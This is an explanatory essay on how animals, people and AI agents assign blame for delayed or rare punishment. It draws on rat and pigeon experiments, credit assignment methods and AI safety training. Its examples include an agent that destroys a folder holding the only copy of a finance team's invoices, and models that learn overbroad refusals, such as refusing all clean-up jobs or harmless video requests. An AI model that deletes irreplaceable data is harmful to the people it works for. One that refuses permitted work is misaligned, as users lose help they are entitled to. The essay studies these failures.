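# Delayed and Sparse Punishment in Animal and Human Learning as Evidence about Learned Avoidance in AI

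## Punishment, avoidance and the problem of assigning blame

Animals and people learn to avoid acts that have turned out badly for them, and engineers train AI systems to do something similar. This is easy when the bad outcome follows immediately and every time. When it comes late or only occasionally, the learner has to work out which of many earlier acts caused it, and may get it wrong.

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task by issuing commands to a computer, has to free up space on a company's server. It first lists the folders and checks their sizes. At step three it deletes a folder that looks temporary but holds the finance team's only copy of last year's invoices. Steps four to nine are sensible, such as compressing old logs and emptying a cache, and at step ten, the last, it writes a summary for the user. The user finds the invoices gone, and the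 agent gets one penalty for the whole job, which doesn't show which of the ten steps it should avoid in future.

A person reading the log would blame step three, but a single penalty at the end doesn't identify which step was wrong. The agent could instead blame the summary, which came last, compressing the logs, touching anything that belongs to the finance team, or accepting clean-up jobs at all. If it settled on the last explanation, it would refuse every clean-up job, which would prevent it from deleting the wrong folder again but also make it useless.

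An AI agent's task usually takes ten to more than a hundred turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how language models learn from the outcomes of their work. Zhang points out that when training gives the whole task one score, a wrong command at turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

### Punishment and two kinds of avoidance

In psychology, punishment is an unwelcome outcome that follows a behaviour and makes it less likely. The word has no moral sense here. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) limits the term to outcomes that the behaviour itself brings about and that are strong enough to reduce it. A shock that a rat notices but ignores is therefore not a punisher. The outcome does not have to be painful. Losing money or food also counts if the loss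 depends on what the learner did, and psychologists call this negative punishment.

Avoidance is behaviour, including holding back, that a learner keeps up because it seems to prevent an unwelcome outcome. It can be active or passive. In *Punishment* (1964), the psychologist Richard Solomon describes two experiments with rats that show the difference. Both use an alley six feet long, with a start box at one end, a goal box at the other and a floor that can deliver a shock.

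In one experiment, a rat can be shocked in the start box and the alley but not in the goal box. The experimenter raises the gate of the start box, waits five seconds and then turns on the shock. The rat usually learns to reach the goal box within the five seconds and so avoids the shock. This is called active avoidance because the rat has to act to stay safe.

In the other experiment, a hungry rat first learns to run down the alley for food. Once it runs steadily, the experimenter takes away the food and electrifies both the alley and the goal box. The rat soon stops running and spends its time in the start box. This is passive avoidance, meaning that the rat stays safe by not doing something.

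Solomon pointed out that each procedure leaves a different thing vague. A rat that has to run knows which act keeps it safe, but the behaviour that brings on the shock could be anything it happened to be doing when the gate went up. For a rat that has to stay put, running brings on the shock, but any behaviour that keeps the rat in the start box prevents it.

The agent on the server is in much the same position as the rat that has to stay put, except that the rat had one obvious act to suspect as the cause of its punishment and the agent has ten. Both can reliably avoid punishment by doing nothing. This makes caution hard to judge from outside, since a learner that has stopped acting for a bad reason can look just like one that has stopped for a good reason.

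A learner can also blame something other than its own action. If a rat gets a shock when it presses a lever while a light is on, it may learn that pressing brings shocks, or it may come to fear the light, the lever or the whole chamber. Learning that something in the surroundings predicts a bad outcome, whatever the learner does, is called Pavlovian fear conditioning. Both kinds of learning make the rat press less, so Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues warn that we can't tell which occurred from the drop in pressing alone. The agent that becomes wary of the finance team's folders has formed a Pavlovian association.

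### Credit assignment, contiguity and contingency

AI researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the general problem of working out which earlier act or event caused a later outcome. When the outcome is bad, "blame" is the more natural word. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as learning how much influence an action has over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The problem is difficult because experience is finite. An agent that could repeat the server job thousands of times, leaving out a different step each time, would soon find the step responsible.

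Without that luxury, a learner needs some rule for dividing up the blame. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Credit Assignment* (2024), compare three such rules. Suppose that the penalty for the lost invoices is ten points:

- Equal credit spreads the penalty evenly, so that every step loses one point, the innocent along with the guilty.
- Exponential credit gives less to each step the further back it lies. If the share halves with every step back from the end, the harmless summary at step ten takes about five points and the deletion at step three takes about 0.04.
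- Temporal-difference credit depends on a running forecast of how the task will end. The learner corrects each forecast in the light of the next one. In the simplest version, the first penalty changes only the forecast at the final step, but over many similar jobs the correction works its way back, until the forecast drops at the deletion itself.

Learners mainly use two kinds of evidence, contiguity and contingency. Contiguity is how close together in time an event and an outcome are. Contingency is how much the chance or rate of the outcome differs between when the event is present and when it is absent. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2012) traces both to David Hume, who held that people infer causes from the order of events, how regularly one follows the other, and how close together they are in time and space.

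A common measure of contingency is ΔP ("delta P"), which *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* sets out as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome, given the event) − P(outcome, given no event)

Suppose the agent has done 100 clean-up jobs and deleted a folder in 20 of them. Penalties followed 8 of those 20 jobs and 4 of the other 80. For deleting, ΔP is 0.40 − 0.05, or 0.35, which is a strong hint. The summary came immediately before all 12 penalties, so on contiguity alone it seems a much more likely cause than the deletions. But it also came at the end of the 88 jobs that drew no penalty, and because the agent has never left it out, the probability of a penalty without a summary, which ΔP requires, is undefined. After only the first job, the agent could not have calculated ΔP for anything.

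The sign of ΔP also separates the two runway experiments. When an act makes a shock more likely, ΔP is positive and the arrangement punishes the act. When the act makes a shock less likely, as running did for the rat with five seconds to spare, ΔP is negative and the arrangement teaches active avoidance. When ΔP is zero, the act doesn't affect the chance of a shock, and a learner that keeps behaving as if it does is showing superstitious behaviour.

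Estimating a probability requires counting separate trials, but much of experience is not divided into trials. In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) therefore prefers to use rates, for example by comparing the number of shocks per minute while a noise is on with the number per minute in the experimental chamber overall.

### Late outcomes and rare outcomes

The penalty on the server was delayed, because seven steps separated it from the mistake. Whether it was also rare depends on how many of the agent's jobs end in a penalty. People often confuse delay with rarity, and Pignatelli and colleagues note the same confusion in the research literature.

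Delay and sparsity can easily occur separately. A shower that takes a minute to respond to the tap gives delayed feedback every time. An electric fence that the farmer switches on one day in thirty gives immediate feedback, but rarely. In AI training, a developer who scores every ten-step task when it ends gives delayed feedback. A developer who checks one answer in a thousand, and penalises a bad one immediately, gives a sparse penalty, which is negative feedback on few occasions relative to the behaviour the developer wants to shape.

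When an outcome is delayed, every step between the act and the outcome is another possible cause. Sometimes these steps matter, as when an agent in a game has to pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens. In other cases, such as the server job, they are irrelevant and the learner has to ignore them. Ignoring them is hard for most credit assignment methods in AI because, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, these methods use recency as a rule of thumb. One common device is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent events that lets a later outcome change what the system learned about them.

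When punishment is rare, the problem is instead a lack of evidence. Suppose that only one reckless deletion in fifty draws a penalty, but the penalty comes instantly. The agent can easily see which act came just before the penalty, but it has also seen forty-nine similar acts go unpunished and might reasonably put the penalty down to bad luck. Pignatelli and colleagues formally define sparsity in a similar way. A problem is sparse when, on average, knowing which action the agent took barely improves a forecast of its total reward. This can happen because the environment is so random that actions hardly matter, or because only a few particular sequences of actions make any difference.

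Marking a mistake at the moment it happens helps a learner connect it to a delayed punishment, as does giving the learner a memory long enough to include the mistake. Neither helps much when punishment is rare, because the learner then mainly needs more cases.

### Three ways an AI system acquires caution

A language model produces text piece by piece, and its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next piece is. Developers can make a model more cautious by changing its weights, which they do in two different ways, or by changing what it reads before it acts.

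Fine-tuning on examples of refusal is the most direct way to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs each one with a refusal, and adjusts the weights to make that refusal more likely. Most developers also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity that training tries to reduce as α times the model's error on the refusals plus (1 − α) times its error on the helpful answers. When α is 1, the model trains on refusals alone. Whatever the value of α, the model learns by copying the answers it is given and is never penalized for trying a bad answer of its own.

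In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5, after a stage of training on examples. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A helpful answer (0.9) that breaks the safety policy in a minor way (0.5) gets a reward of 0.45. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. Since the reward is never negative, the penalty is a loss of reward, which closely resembles negative punishment.

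Written lessons don't change the model's weights. After a task, the agent or a companion program records what went wrong and what to do about it, and the agent reads this record, known as agent memory, before later tasks. After the server job, the note might be "check for backups before deleting" or the more sweeping "never delete folders". *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar environments, includes a case of a sweeping lesson.

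Only reinforcement learning with a penalty is punishment in the psychologist's sense. The system does something, a bad outcome follows, and the outcome makes that behaviour less likely. Fine-tuning on refusals involves no act by the model and no outcome. A written lesson may come from a real failure, but the agent then avoids the behaviour because it is following an instruction, even if it wrote the instruction itself. If the note is deleted, the agent loses the caution too.

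All three methods can still produce a spurious safety heuristic, which is a rule of caution about a feature that accompanied the bad outcome but did not cause it. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* (Riley, Manke and Huang, 2022) describes an example from early work on pest control. Rzóska fed rats a food mixed with poison. The rats later refused that food but readily ate the same poison in a different one. Rzóska concluded that they had blamed the food for their illness. Their rule kept them away from a harmless food but not from the poison.

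For language models, Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as genuine customers. The deceit is the reason to refuse, but fine-tuning also pairs the refusal with the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" in the request. A model that learned to refuse because of those phrases might turn away someone who wanted help with a birthday video, an error called over-refusal.

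There are five main views about how learners assign blame and why mistaken blame sometimes persists. The oldest and simplest is that learners blame whatever happened closest in time to the punishment, so the agent on the server would tend to blame its summary. A second view puts more weight on prior expectations about which causes go with which effects, so that a person with an upset stomach suspects dinner rather than something they saw. Gallistel holds that learners look back from the outcome over a record of past events and compare rates, which would let them connect events that are very far apart in time. A more pessimistic view is that rare punishment usually fails to teach because the learner never links it to the act. The fifth view is that mistaken avoidance may last because a learner that stays away from something harmless never finds out that it is harmless.

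## The view that nearness in time decides what is blamed

In the oldest account of blame, a bad outcome counts less against an act the longer ago the act happened. The agent on the server could assign blame this way without understanding folders or backups, because it would only need to remember its last few steps.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote in 1913 that a satisfying outcome strengthens the response it accompanies or follows, and that an annoying outcome weakens it. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) describes how Thorndike later came to doubt the claim about annoying outcomes. By 1932 he had seen so many punishments fail that he thought they weakened a response "little or not at all". Other psychologists thought punishment could work if it came quickly. John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wrote in 1924 that it was ridiculous to expect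 a beating in the evening to stop a child from repeating what he had done that morning, but he defended a mild rap if the parent caught the child in the act.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner stated the view in its purest form in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He used "reinforcement" for an outcome, such as food, that makes the behaviour before it more likely. He wrote that calling a reinforcement contingent on a response may mean only that it follows the response. He presumed that animals learn from "the temporal relation only", whether or not the response caused the outcome.

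A rule that blames the most recent act is often right, because pain can quickly follow the act that caused it. A hot pan, for example, hurts within a second of being touched. The rule also takes little memory, since it only requires keeping track of the last few seconds, and it works without any prior knowledge of what causes what.

### Late shocks

If the view is right, the longer a shock is delayed after an act, the less it should suppress that act. Leon Kamin tested this in 1959 with rats in a two-compartment shuttlebox. As Church describes the experiment, Kamin first taught the rats to cross to the other compartment within ten seconds of a signal to avoid a 1.1-milliampere (mA) shock. Once a rat had done this eleven times in a row, Kamin reversed the rule, so that staying put was safe and crossing within ten seconds brought a shock, either immediately or 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds later.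 A control group could cross without any shock.

The longer the shock was delayed, the more times the rats crossed before they stopped. This delay gradient is what the view predicts. But the rats shocked after a 40-second delay still stopped much sooner than the control group. Kamin thought shock had a general emotional effect, whatever the rat had done to bring it on. A rat frightened of the whole box does less of everything, including crossing.

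Other experiments from the period mostly agree that timing matters, though Church lists one maze experiment that found a gradient and another that didn't. In Lichtenstein's experiment, a difference of moments affected whether dogs kept eating. Ten dogs got a two-second shock to the foreleg as they began to eat. They refused food after an average of 1.7 shocks and ate nothing in the same apparatus on the next three days, though they were offered food 20 times a day. Three other dogs were shocked when the food appeared, before they had started eating, and they went on eating. Church suggests that these dogs might have feared the food without being afraid to eat it. Three dogs is a very small group, but the result fits the idea that a shock discourages the act it coincides with.

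The psychologist William Estes doubted that the timing of the shock explained much. In 1944 he trained rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. For ten minutes, one group got a severe shock after every press. Another group got a shock about every 30 seconds, but never during a press or immediately after one. Both groups pressed less than unshocked rats, by similar amounts. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that nearness in time decides what is blamed, because only the first group's shocks came right after presses.

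Later experiments showed that shocks that depend on what an animal does have different effects from shocks it can't avoid. Hunt and Brady sounded a three-minute signal while rats were pressing a lever for food. Some rats got a shock for every press during the signal, and others got two shocks at the end of it whatever they did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal, but the rats with unavoidable shocks crouched, froze and defecated, and they also pressed less when there was no signal. The rats shocked for pressing repeatedly started to press and then stopped. In a similar experiment with pigeons, Azrin found that shocks reduced pecking far more when they depended on a peck.

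Church concluded that shocks frighten animals in general and also suppress the particular act that produces them. He pointed out that these comparisons were weakened because none of the experimenters had given both groups the same number of shocks at the same times.

An experiment from a few years later suggests how quickly blame for the act fades. In *The Interactive Effects of Delay and Intensity of Shock*, Cohen (1968) trained rats to press a lever for food and varied both the strength of the shock and its delay. An immediate shock substantially reduced pressing at about 0.20 mA, but a shock delayed by 7, 14 or 28 seconds had to be about 0.50 mA or more to do the same. A delay of only seven seconds therefore raised the required strength about two and a half times, and the required strength was roughly the same at 28 seconds.

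Cohen compared this with an experiment by Annau and Kamin, in which a shock followed a signal regardless of what the rat was doing. The shock had to be at least 0.49 mA to make rats press less. Church mentions that a shock of 0.28 mA, though too weak to have this effect, still worked as a punishment.

The match between 0.49 and 0.50 mA suggests that a shock delayed by seven seconds may deter a rat only if it is strong enough to frighten the rat regardless of what it did. On this explanation, the delay removes any extra deterrence from blaming the lever press. The explanation is tentative because it rests on comparing two different procedures, but it fits Kamin's results, in which rats shocked after the longest delay still responded less than rats that received no shocks.

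### Not knowing and not caring

Late punishment can fail to deter even when the learner knows what caused it. Someone may spend a month's rent in a bar knowing that this will lead to eviction, because eviction is weeks away. Psychologists call this discounting. Discounting makes punishment deter less the longer it is delayed, and so does failing to connect the punishment to the act. This delay gradient alone therefore can't show that a learner has blamed the wrong act.

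Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, tried to tell the two apart. They gave 20 rats a choice between a lever that delivered one food pellet and a lever that delivered three pellets and a mild shock. In each session the shock at first came immediately, then with a growing delay, and in the last part of the session not at all. After about 30 sessions of practice, the rats chose the lever with the shock this often:

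| Delay of the shock | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate) | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| No shock | 83% | 45% |

A shock delayed by 16 seconds deterred the rats hardly more than no shock. But the delays always increased over the session, so the rats may also have become used to the shocks.

The rats moved less while waiting after they pressed the shock lever than after they pressed the safe one. Rats tend to freeze when they expect pain, so Liley and colleagues concluded that the rats knew the shock was coming but minded it less. If so, the rats had correctly blamed the lever for the shock.

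This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Liley and colleagues had to average movement over all the delays, so they couldn't check whether the rats still expected a shock that came 16 seconds late. A rat with three pellets to eat also has more reason to stay still than a rat with one.

In a further test, pressing the lever that led to a shock turned on a light, which stayed on until the shock arrived. Both sexes then chose that lever less often. The light may have helped the rats connect the press to the shock, or it may have reminded them of a shock they already expected.

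Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, let 48 male rats choose how many times to press a lever that delivered both a sugar pellet and a shock. The shocks grew longer as the rat continued. The rats pressed about 22 times per session when the shocks were immediate. A three-second delay made no reliable difference overall, but they pressed about 48 times with a six-second delay and about 51 times with a twelve-second delay. The total electric charge they accepted rose from 0.97 to 8.17 millicoulombs.

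Solinas and colleagues then split the rats at the median, according to how much immediate shock they had accepted, into a more resistant half and a more sensitive half. The resistant rats accepted more shock when it was delayed by three seconds than when it was immediate, but the sensitive rats did so only when the delay reached twelve seconds. Solinas and colleagues describe the halves as two populations, but a median split divides any group in two, so the rats may have varied along a single range.

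The sensitive rats also pressed less on the day after a session with shocks, when pressing was safe. This drop was about the same whether the shocks had been immediate or delayed by twelve seconds. The drop looks like fear of the chamber, since it carried over to a safe day and didn't depend on timing. Together with the results of Kamin and Cohen, it suggests that how soon a shock follows an act matters a lot for whether an animal blames the act, but much less for whether it fears the place.

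People are also worse at learning from late outcomes. In *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, Perez and Urcelay (2025) asked 290 people across three experiments to play stockbrokers who bought shares in two companies by pressing keys. The game was set in two cities. People saw the result of a purchase immediately in one city and five seconds later in the other, and they pressed less often when the result was late. Two of the experiments also asked which key went with which company. People got an average of 0.96 out of 2 right for the city with late results, compared with 1.24 for the other.

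Perez and Urcelay then told everyone that one company had crashed and the other was doing better. People pressed more for the better company in the city with immediate results, but did not reliably favor either company in the city with late results. The effect was small, and the main planned analysis detected it only with all three experiments combined. The study supports a delay gradient in people, but its outcomes were rewards, so it does not show how steep the gradient is for punishment.

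Delay doesn't always impair learning this much. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), an article on learning in autism, cites experiments in which people were much better at judging delayed causes once they had cues about how the trials worked. Nearness in time alone doesn't explain this, but a learner that expects a delay can look further back for the cause. A more serious exception is that rats learn to reject a flavour even when they fall ill hours after tasting it.

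### Eligibility traces

Engineers have built a delay gradient into some learning systems. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, blame moves back only one step each time the system repeats a task. An eligibility trace speeds this up. When an outcome is better or worse than predicted, the system corrects many earlier steps at once.

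Every act has a trace, which is a number that jumps to 1 when the system performs the act and then shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. When a penalty arrives unexpectedly, the system lowers the value of each recent act by this amount:

loss of value = learning rate × size of the surprise × trace

Suppose the trace keeps 0.9 of its strength per step, the learning rate is 0.1 and the penalty is ten points. The act just before the penalty has a trace of 1, so it loses 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1 point. An act ten steps earlier has a trace of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it loses about 0.35 points. The calculation is the same whether or not either act contributed to the penalty.

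In the server job, the deletion came seven steps before the summary, so its trace is about 0.48 and it gets roughly half as much blame as the harmless summary. The deletion gets 7% of the total blame for all ten steps, and the other 93% goes to the nine harmless steps.

Engineers can change the rate at which the trace fades, but no rate singles out the deletion. If the trace halves at every step, as in the earlier example of exponential credit, the deletion gets almost no blame. If the trace keeps 0.99 of its strength at every step, the deletion gets 93% as much blame as the summary, but almost everything else gets a similar amount.

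Routine acts can receive especially heavy blame. In another common version of the rule, the trace grows by 1 each time the system performs the act, instead of returning to 1. An agent that checked which folder it was in at each of the ten steps would end with a trace of about 6.5 for checking. A penalty at the end would then count more than six times as heavily against checking as against the summary.

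With enough experience, however, the rule can correct its own mistakes. Take the hundred clean-up jobs described earlier, in which penalties followed 8 of the 20 jobs with a deletion and 12 of the 100 jobs overall. Every job ended in a summary. Suppose that each penalty is ten points and that the deletion always comes at step three. If we multiply each penalty by the trace and leave out the learning rate, the average blame for each act is:

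- deletion: 0.48 × (8 × 10) / 20, or about 1.9 points each time
- summary: 1 × (12 × 10) / 100, or 1.2 points each time

After one bad job, the summary was blamed twice as much as the deletion, but after a hundred jobs the deletion is blamed more. If the system also learns to expect an average penalty of 1.2 points per job, only departures from that average affect blame, and the blame on the summary averages out to zero. Probably the best argument for the view is that a learner that notices only what came shortly before each outcome can eventually track contingency fairly well, if it sees enough cases with and without the act.

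Animals seem to have something like an eligibility trace. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, put thirsty rats in front of a panel with 20 holes. Poking a nose into one of the holes produced water once a set time had passed since the last drink. For each poke, Johansen and colleagues recorded how long before the water it came and whether the rat repeated it before the next drink. They described the influence of the water on a poke t seconds earlier with an exponential curve:

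influence = c × e^(−λt) + b

Here b is the chance that the rat would repeat the poke anyway, c is the extra influence on a poke made just before the water, and λ is the rate at which that influence fades. In an ordinary laboratory strain, λ was 0.38 per second, so the influence halved about every 1.8 seconds. In a strain that researchers use as a model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, λ was 0.63 per second, so the influence halved about every 1.1 seconds.

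These figures are for water, and the gradient for punishment may be steeper or shallower. The formula also assumes that a given delay always has the same effect, whereas in Gallistel's rival account the effect depends on how far apart the outcomes usually are.

An exponential trace describes some people better than others. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) had people choose one picture from each pair they saw. Choosing a certain picture earned nothing at the time but led to a reward on a later trial with a different pair, whichever picture they chose then. A learner with a short trace would credit the later choice. As the title indicates, people varied in how they responded.

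### Skinner's pigeons

If nearness in time is all that matters, animals should learn from outcomes that their behaviour did not cause. Skinner tested this by putting hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day and giving them five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they did.

Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between feeds. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

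Skinner thought the explanation was obvious. A bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, so it turns more often. This makes it more likely to be turning when the food next arrives, which strengthens the habit. The feeds have to come close together, because otherwise the bird makes many unrewarded turns between them and the habit dies out. Skinner found that an interval of 15 seconds worked very well and a minute much less well, although a bird that already had a habit kept it up at longer intervals.

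The habits could last a long time. One bird developed a hop from its right foot to its left while Skinner was feeding it once a minute. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit nearly disappeared. The hop returned when he resumed feeding. Skinner then extinguished it again, and this time the bird began walking around the cage. We would expect such a change if chance determines which act is credited with producing the food.

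Skinner compared the pigeons to people with rituals for changing their luck at cards, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He stood by the result for the rest of his career. He later called it a "surefire lecture demonstration" and described the form of the ritual as unpredictable, in a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment and recorded far more detail. Four pigeons got food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged eight seconds. Some continued for more than a hundred daily sessions. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each kind of behaviour, so that she and Staddon could work out what the birds tended to do in each second after a feed.

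Staddon and Simmelhag divided the behaviour into two types, interim activities and the terminal response. Interim activities, such as turning, wing flapping or pecking the floor, came soon after eating and varied a lot from bird to bird. The terminal response began later in the interval and continued until the food came. All four birds ended up with nearly the same terminal response, pecking at the wall where the food appeared.

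Both findings are a problem for Skinner's explanation. The turning and flapping rarely happened just before food, so accidental reward can't easily explain them, even though they look like the superstitions he described. The pecking did happen just before food, but if chance had selected it, the four birds should have ended up doing different things. The general pattern of behaviour also hardly changed when Staddon and Simmelhag required the birds to peck for food.

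Staddon and Simmelhag thought the pecking had more in common with Pavlovian conditioning, because the birds came to expect food at a certain time and did what pigeons do when food is near. They cited an experiment by Williams and Williams in which a key lit up shortly before food. The pigeons began to peck the key and kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. If they had learned only from what followed their pecks, they should have stopped.

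Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe these as the two main explanations of superstition in pigeons, and call them the accidental response-contingency hypothesis and the stimulus-substitution hypothesis. Staddon and Simmelhag have the better evidence, since they recorded when each behaviour occurred. But Skinner's hopping bird doesn't fit their account neatly. It began to hop between 10 and 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next feed, so its terminal response, in their sense, was hopping rather than pecking. Accidental reward may explain some superstitions, even if it doesn't explain most.

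### Accidental punishment

Skinner's explanation works less well when the accidental outcome is bad. Accidental food makes an act more common, and so more likely to coincide with food again, but accidental shock has the opposite effect. If a rat that gets shocks at random is shocked while grooming and then grooms less, the next shock will probably arrive while it is doing something else, such as sniffing or rearing up. The blame moves from one act to another, and the rat may end up doing very little. Estes's results are consistent with this, since his rats pressed the lever less even though no shock ever came immediately after a press.

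A bad outcome can still create a lasting ritual because its end brings relief. Church points out that if a shock lasts several seconds, the animal may learn to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the shock stopped. The relief works like a reward, so the loop Skinner described can operate as it does with food and would produce a superstitious form of avoidance.

A single accidental punishment is different because no later shocks can shift the blame to something else. Whether the learner keeps avoiding the act depends on whether it ever tries it again.

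People also give credit to things they know don't matter. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two coloured options on a screen. Each colour had its own chance of earning a coin, which became real money at the end. The colours appeared in random positions, and before starting, people had to pass a quiz on the rules, including that position was irrelevant.

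In the first experiment, with 504 people, Ben-Artzi and colleagues looked at trials where both colours differed from those on the previous trial. People were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just earned a coin than if it hadn't, even though the previous result should have had no effect on which side they chose.

People kept the habit through three days of practice in a second experiment, and those who relied more on position earned less. When Ben-Artzi and colleagues made position matter and colour irrelevant, people gave credit to colour. The effect was stronger in people with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

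This is some of the best evidence that nearness in time affects learning even when the learner knows it shouldn't. But the effect was small, and people still learned mainly from the feature that mattered. The worst outcome was only a black coin worth nothing, so the experiments can't show whether people assign blame for pain or loss in the same way.

### What the view predicts about AI

The view predicts that an AI agent will avoid whatever it did just before a penalty. If penalties come at the end of a task, the agent should become less likely to write summaries, report that it has finished or do anything else that usually comes last. It should be slower to stop making mistakes near the beginning. The prediction applies most directly to training methods that assign more blame to later steps, which not all methods do.

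Developers could test this view by adding a few harmless steps between a mistake and its penalty. If nearness in time decides what is blamed, the agent should then avoid the mistake less and the added steps more. Developers could also train two copies of an agent on the same mistake, but have one finish the job by writing a summary and the other by emptying a cache. The first copy should come to avoid writing summaries, and the second emptying caches. After many more penalties, and enough jobs that end in other ways, both copies should gradually come to avoid the mistake itself instead.

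## The view that prior expectations decide what is blamed

The second view is that people and animals assign blame using prior expectations, or priors, about which kinds of event cause which kinds of outcome. For example, someone who wakes in the night feeling sick suspects dinner, even though they have since brushed their teeth, read a book and turned off the lamp.

In the server job, an eligibility trace that kept 0.9 of its strength per step gave the deletion at step three only 7% of the blame. Suppose the agent has a prior that a deletion is 50 times as likely as any other step to cause a serious complaint, and multiplies the deletion's trace by 50. The deletion's share then rises to about 80%. The agent can learn the right lesson from one penalty, while a learner that relied only on nearness in time would need many.

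Such priors could come from evolution or from an animal's own past. Most of the evidence comes from conditioned taste aversion, the learned rejection of a flavour that was followed by illness.

### Bright, noisy water

In the early 1950s the psychologist John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation on rats at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. He noticed that after radiation made the rats ill, they refused water from the plastic bottles they had drunk from beforehand, but would drink it from glass ones. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water an unfamiliar taste. He gave rats sweet saccharin water during radiation. After a single exposure they avoided the sweet water for more than a month, but they seldom avoided the compartment where they had been irradiated.

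In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling tested whether the kind of outcome affects what a rat blames. Thirsty rats licked a spout that gave them flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a clicking noise. The taste, the light and the noise therefore came at the same time and depended on the same act. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, describes three groups, each with a different unpleasant outcome:

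- One group got X-rays, which made the rats ill.
- Another group drank lithium chloride, which rats can't tell from ordinary salt water but which made them ill.
- The last group got an electric shock two seconds after drinking.

The training took several days, with days of plain water in between. Garcia and Koelling then tested the rats on the flavoured water alone and on plain water with the light and noise. The rats that had been ill drank much less of the flavoured water but went on drinking the "bright, noisy" water. The shocked rats did the opposite.

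Nearness in time can't explain this, because the taste, the light and the noise were equally close to the outcome. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the strength of the cues or outcomes can't explain it either. If tastes were easier to notice than lights and noises, the shocked rats would also have avoided the taste more than the light and noise. If illness were worse than shock, the ill rats would have avoided the light and noise more than the shocked rats did. Psychologists call the result selective association, the tendency to link some kinds of cue with some kinds of outcome far more readily than with others. People usually treat it as a discovery about food poisoning, but Domjan thinks it reveals just as much about fear, because the shocked rats did not link the taste with pain.

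Several journals rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) recalled in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*. He and his colleagues ran the experiment again with food pellets that differed in size or flavour. Shocks made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain flavour.

### Objections and better controls

The 1966 experiment had no control groups, so it couldn't show how much the rats would have drunk if nothing bad had happened, or whether they had connected the cue with the outcome. Illness might make a rat wary of any taste for a while, and a shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, regardless of which cue came first. Psychologists call this sensitisation. Domjan recounts that M. E. Bitterman attacked the whole field over missing controls in 1975, and that Rescorla and Holland made the sensitisation argument more calmly a year later.

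Garcia was impatient with such criticism and said he was "sick of pseudoconditioning", a related idea. He also pointed out that in one of his earlier studies, rats irradiated after drinking plain water did not later avoid saccharin.

The critics were partly right. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that rats that had just been shocked avoided an unfamiliar light or noise but not an unfamiliar taste. Rats that had received a lithium injection 35 minutes earlier avoided an unfamiliar taste but not a light or noise. The effect was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after an injection. But in an experiment with several training sessions, wariness from one session might still affect what a rat noticed in the next.

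In 1981 Miller and Domjan avoided this problem by training each rat only once and giving every rat in the main groups both a shock and an illness. Each of these rats licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. It then received either the shock or the illness, and received the other a day later. On three more days it spent time in the apparatus with no shock or illness, so that any fear of the place would fade. On day six it could choose between its cue and plain water.

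| Cue | What followed the cue | What came a day later | Did the rats avoid the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Shock | Illness | Almost completely |
| Light | Illness | Shock | No |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | No (baseline) |
| Taste | Illness | Shock | Almost completely |
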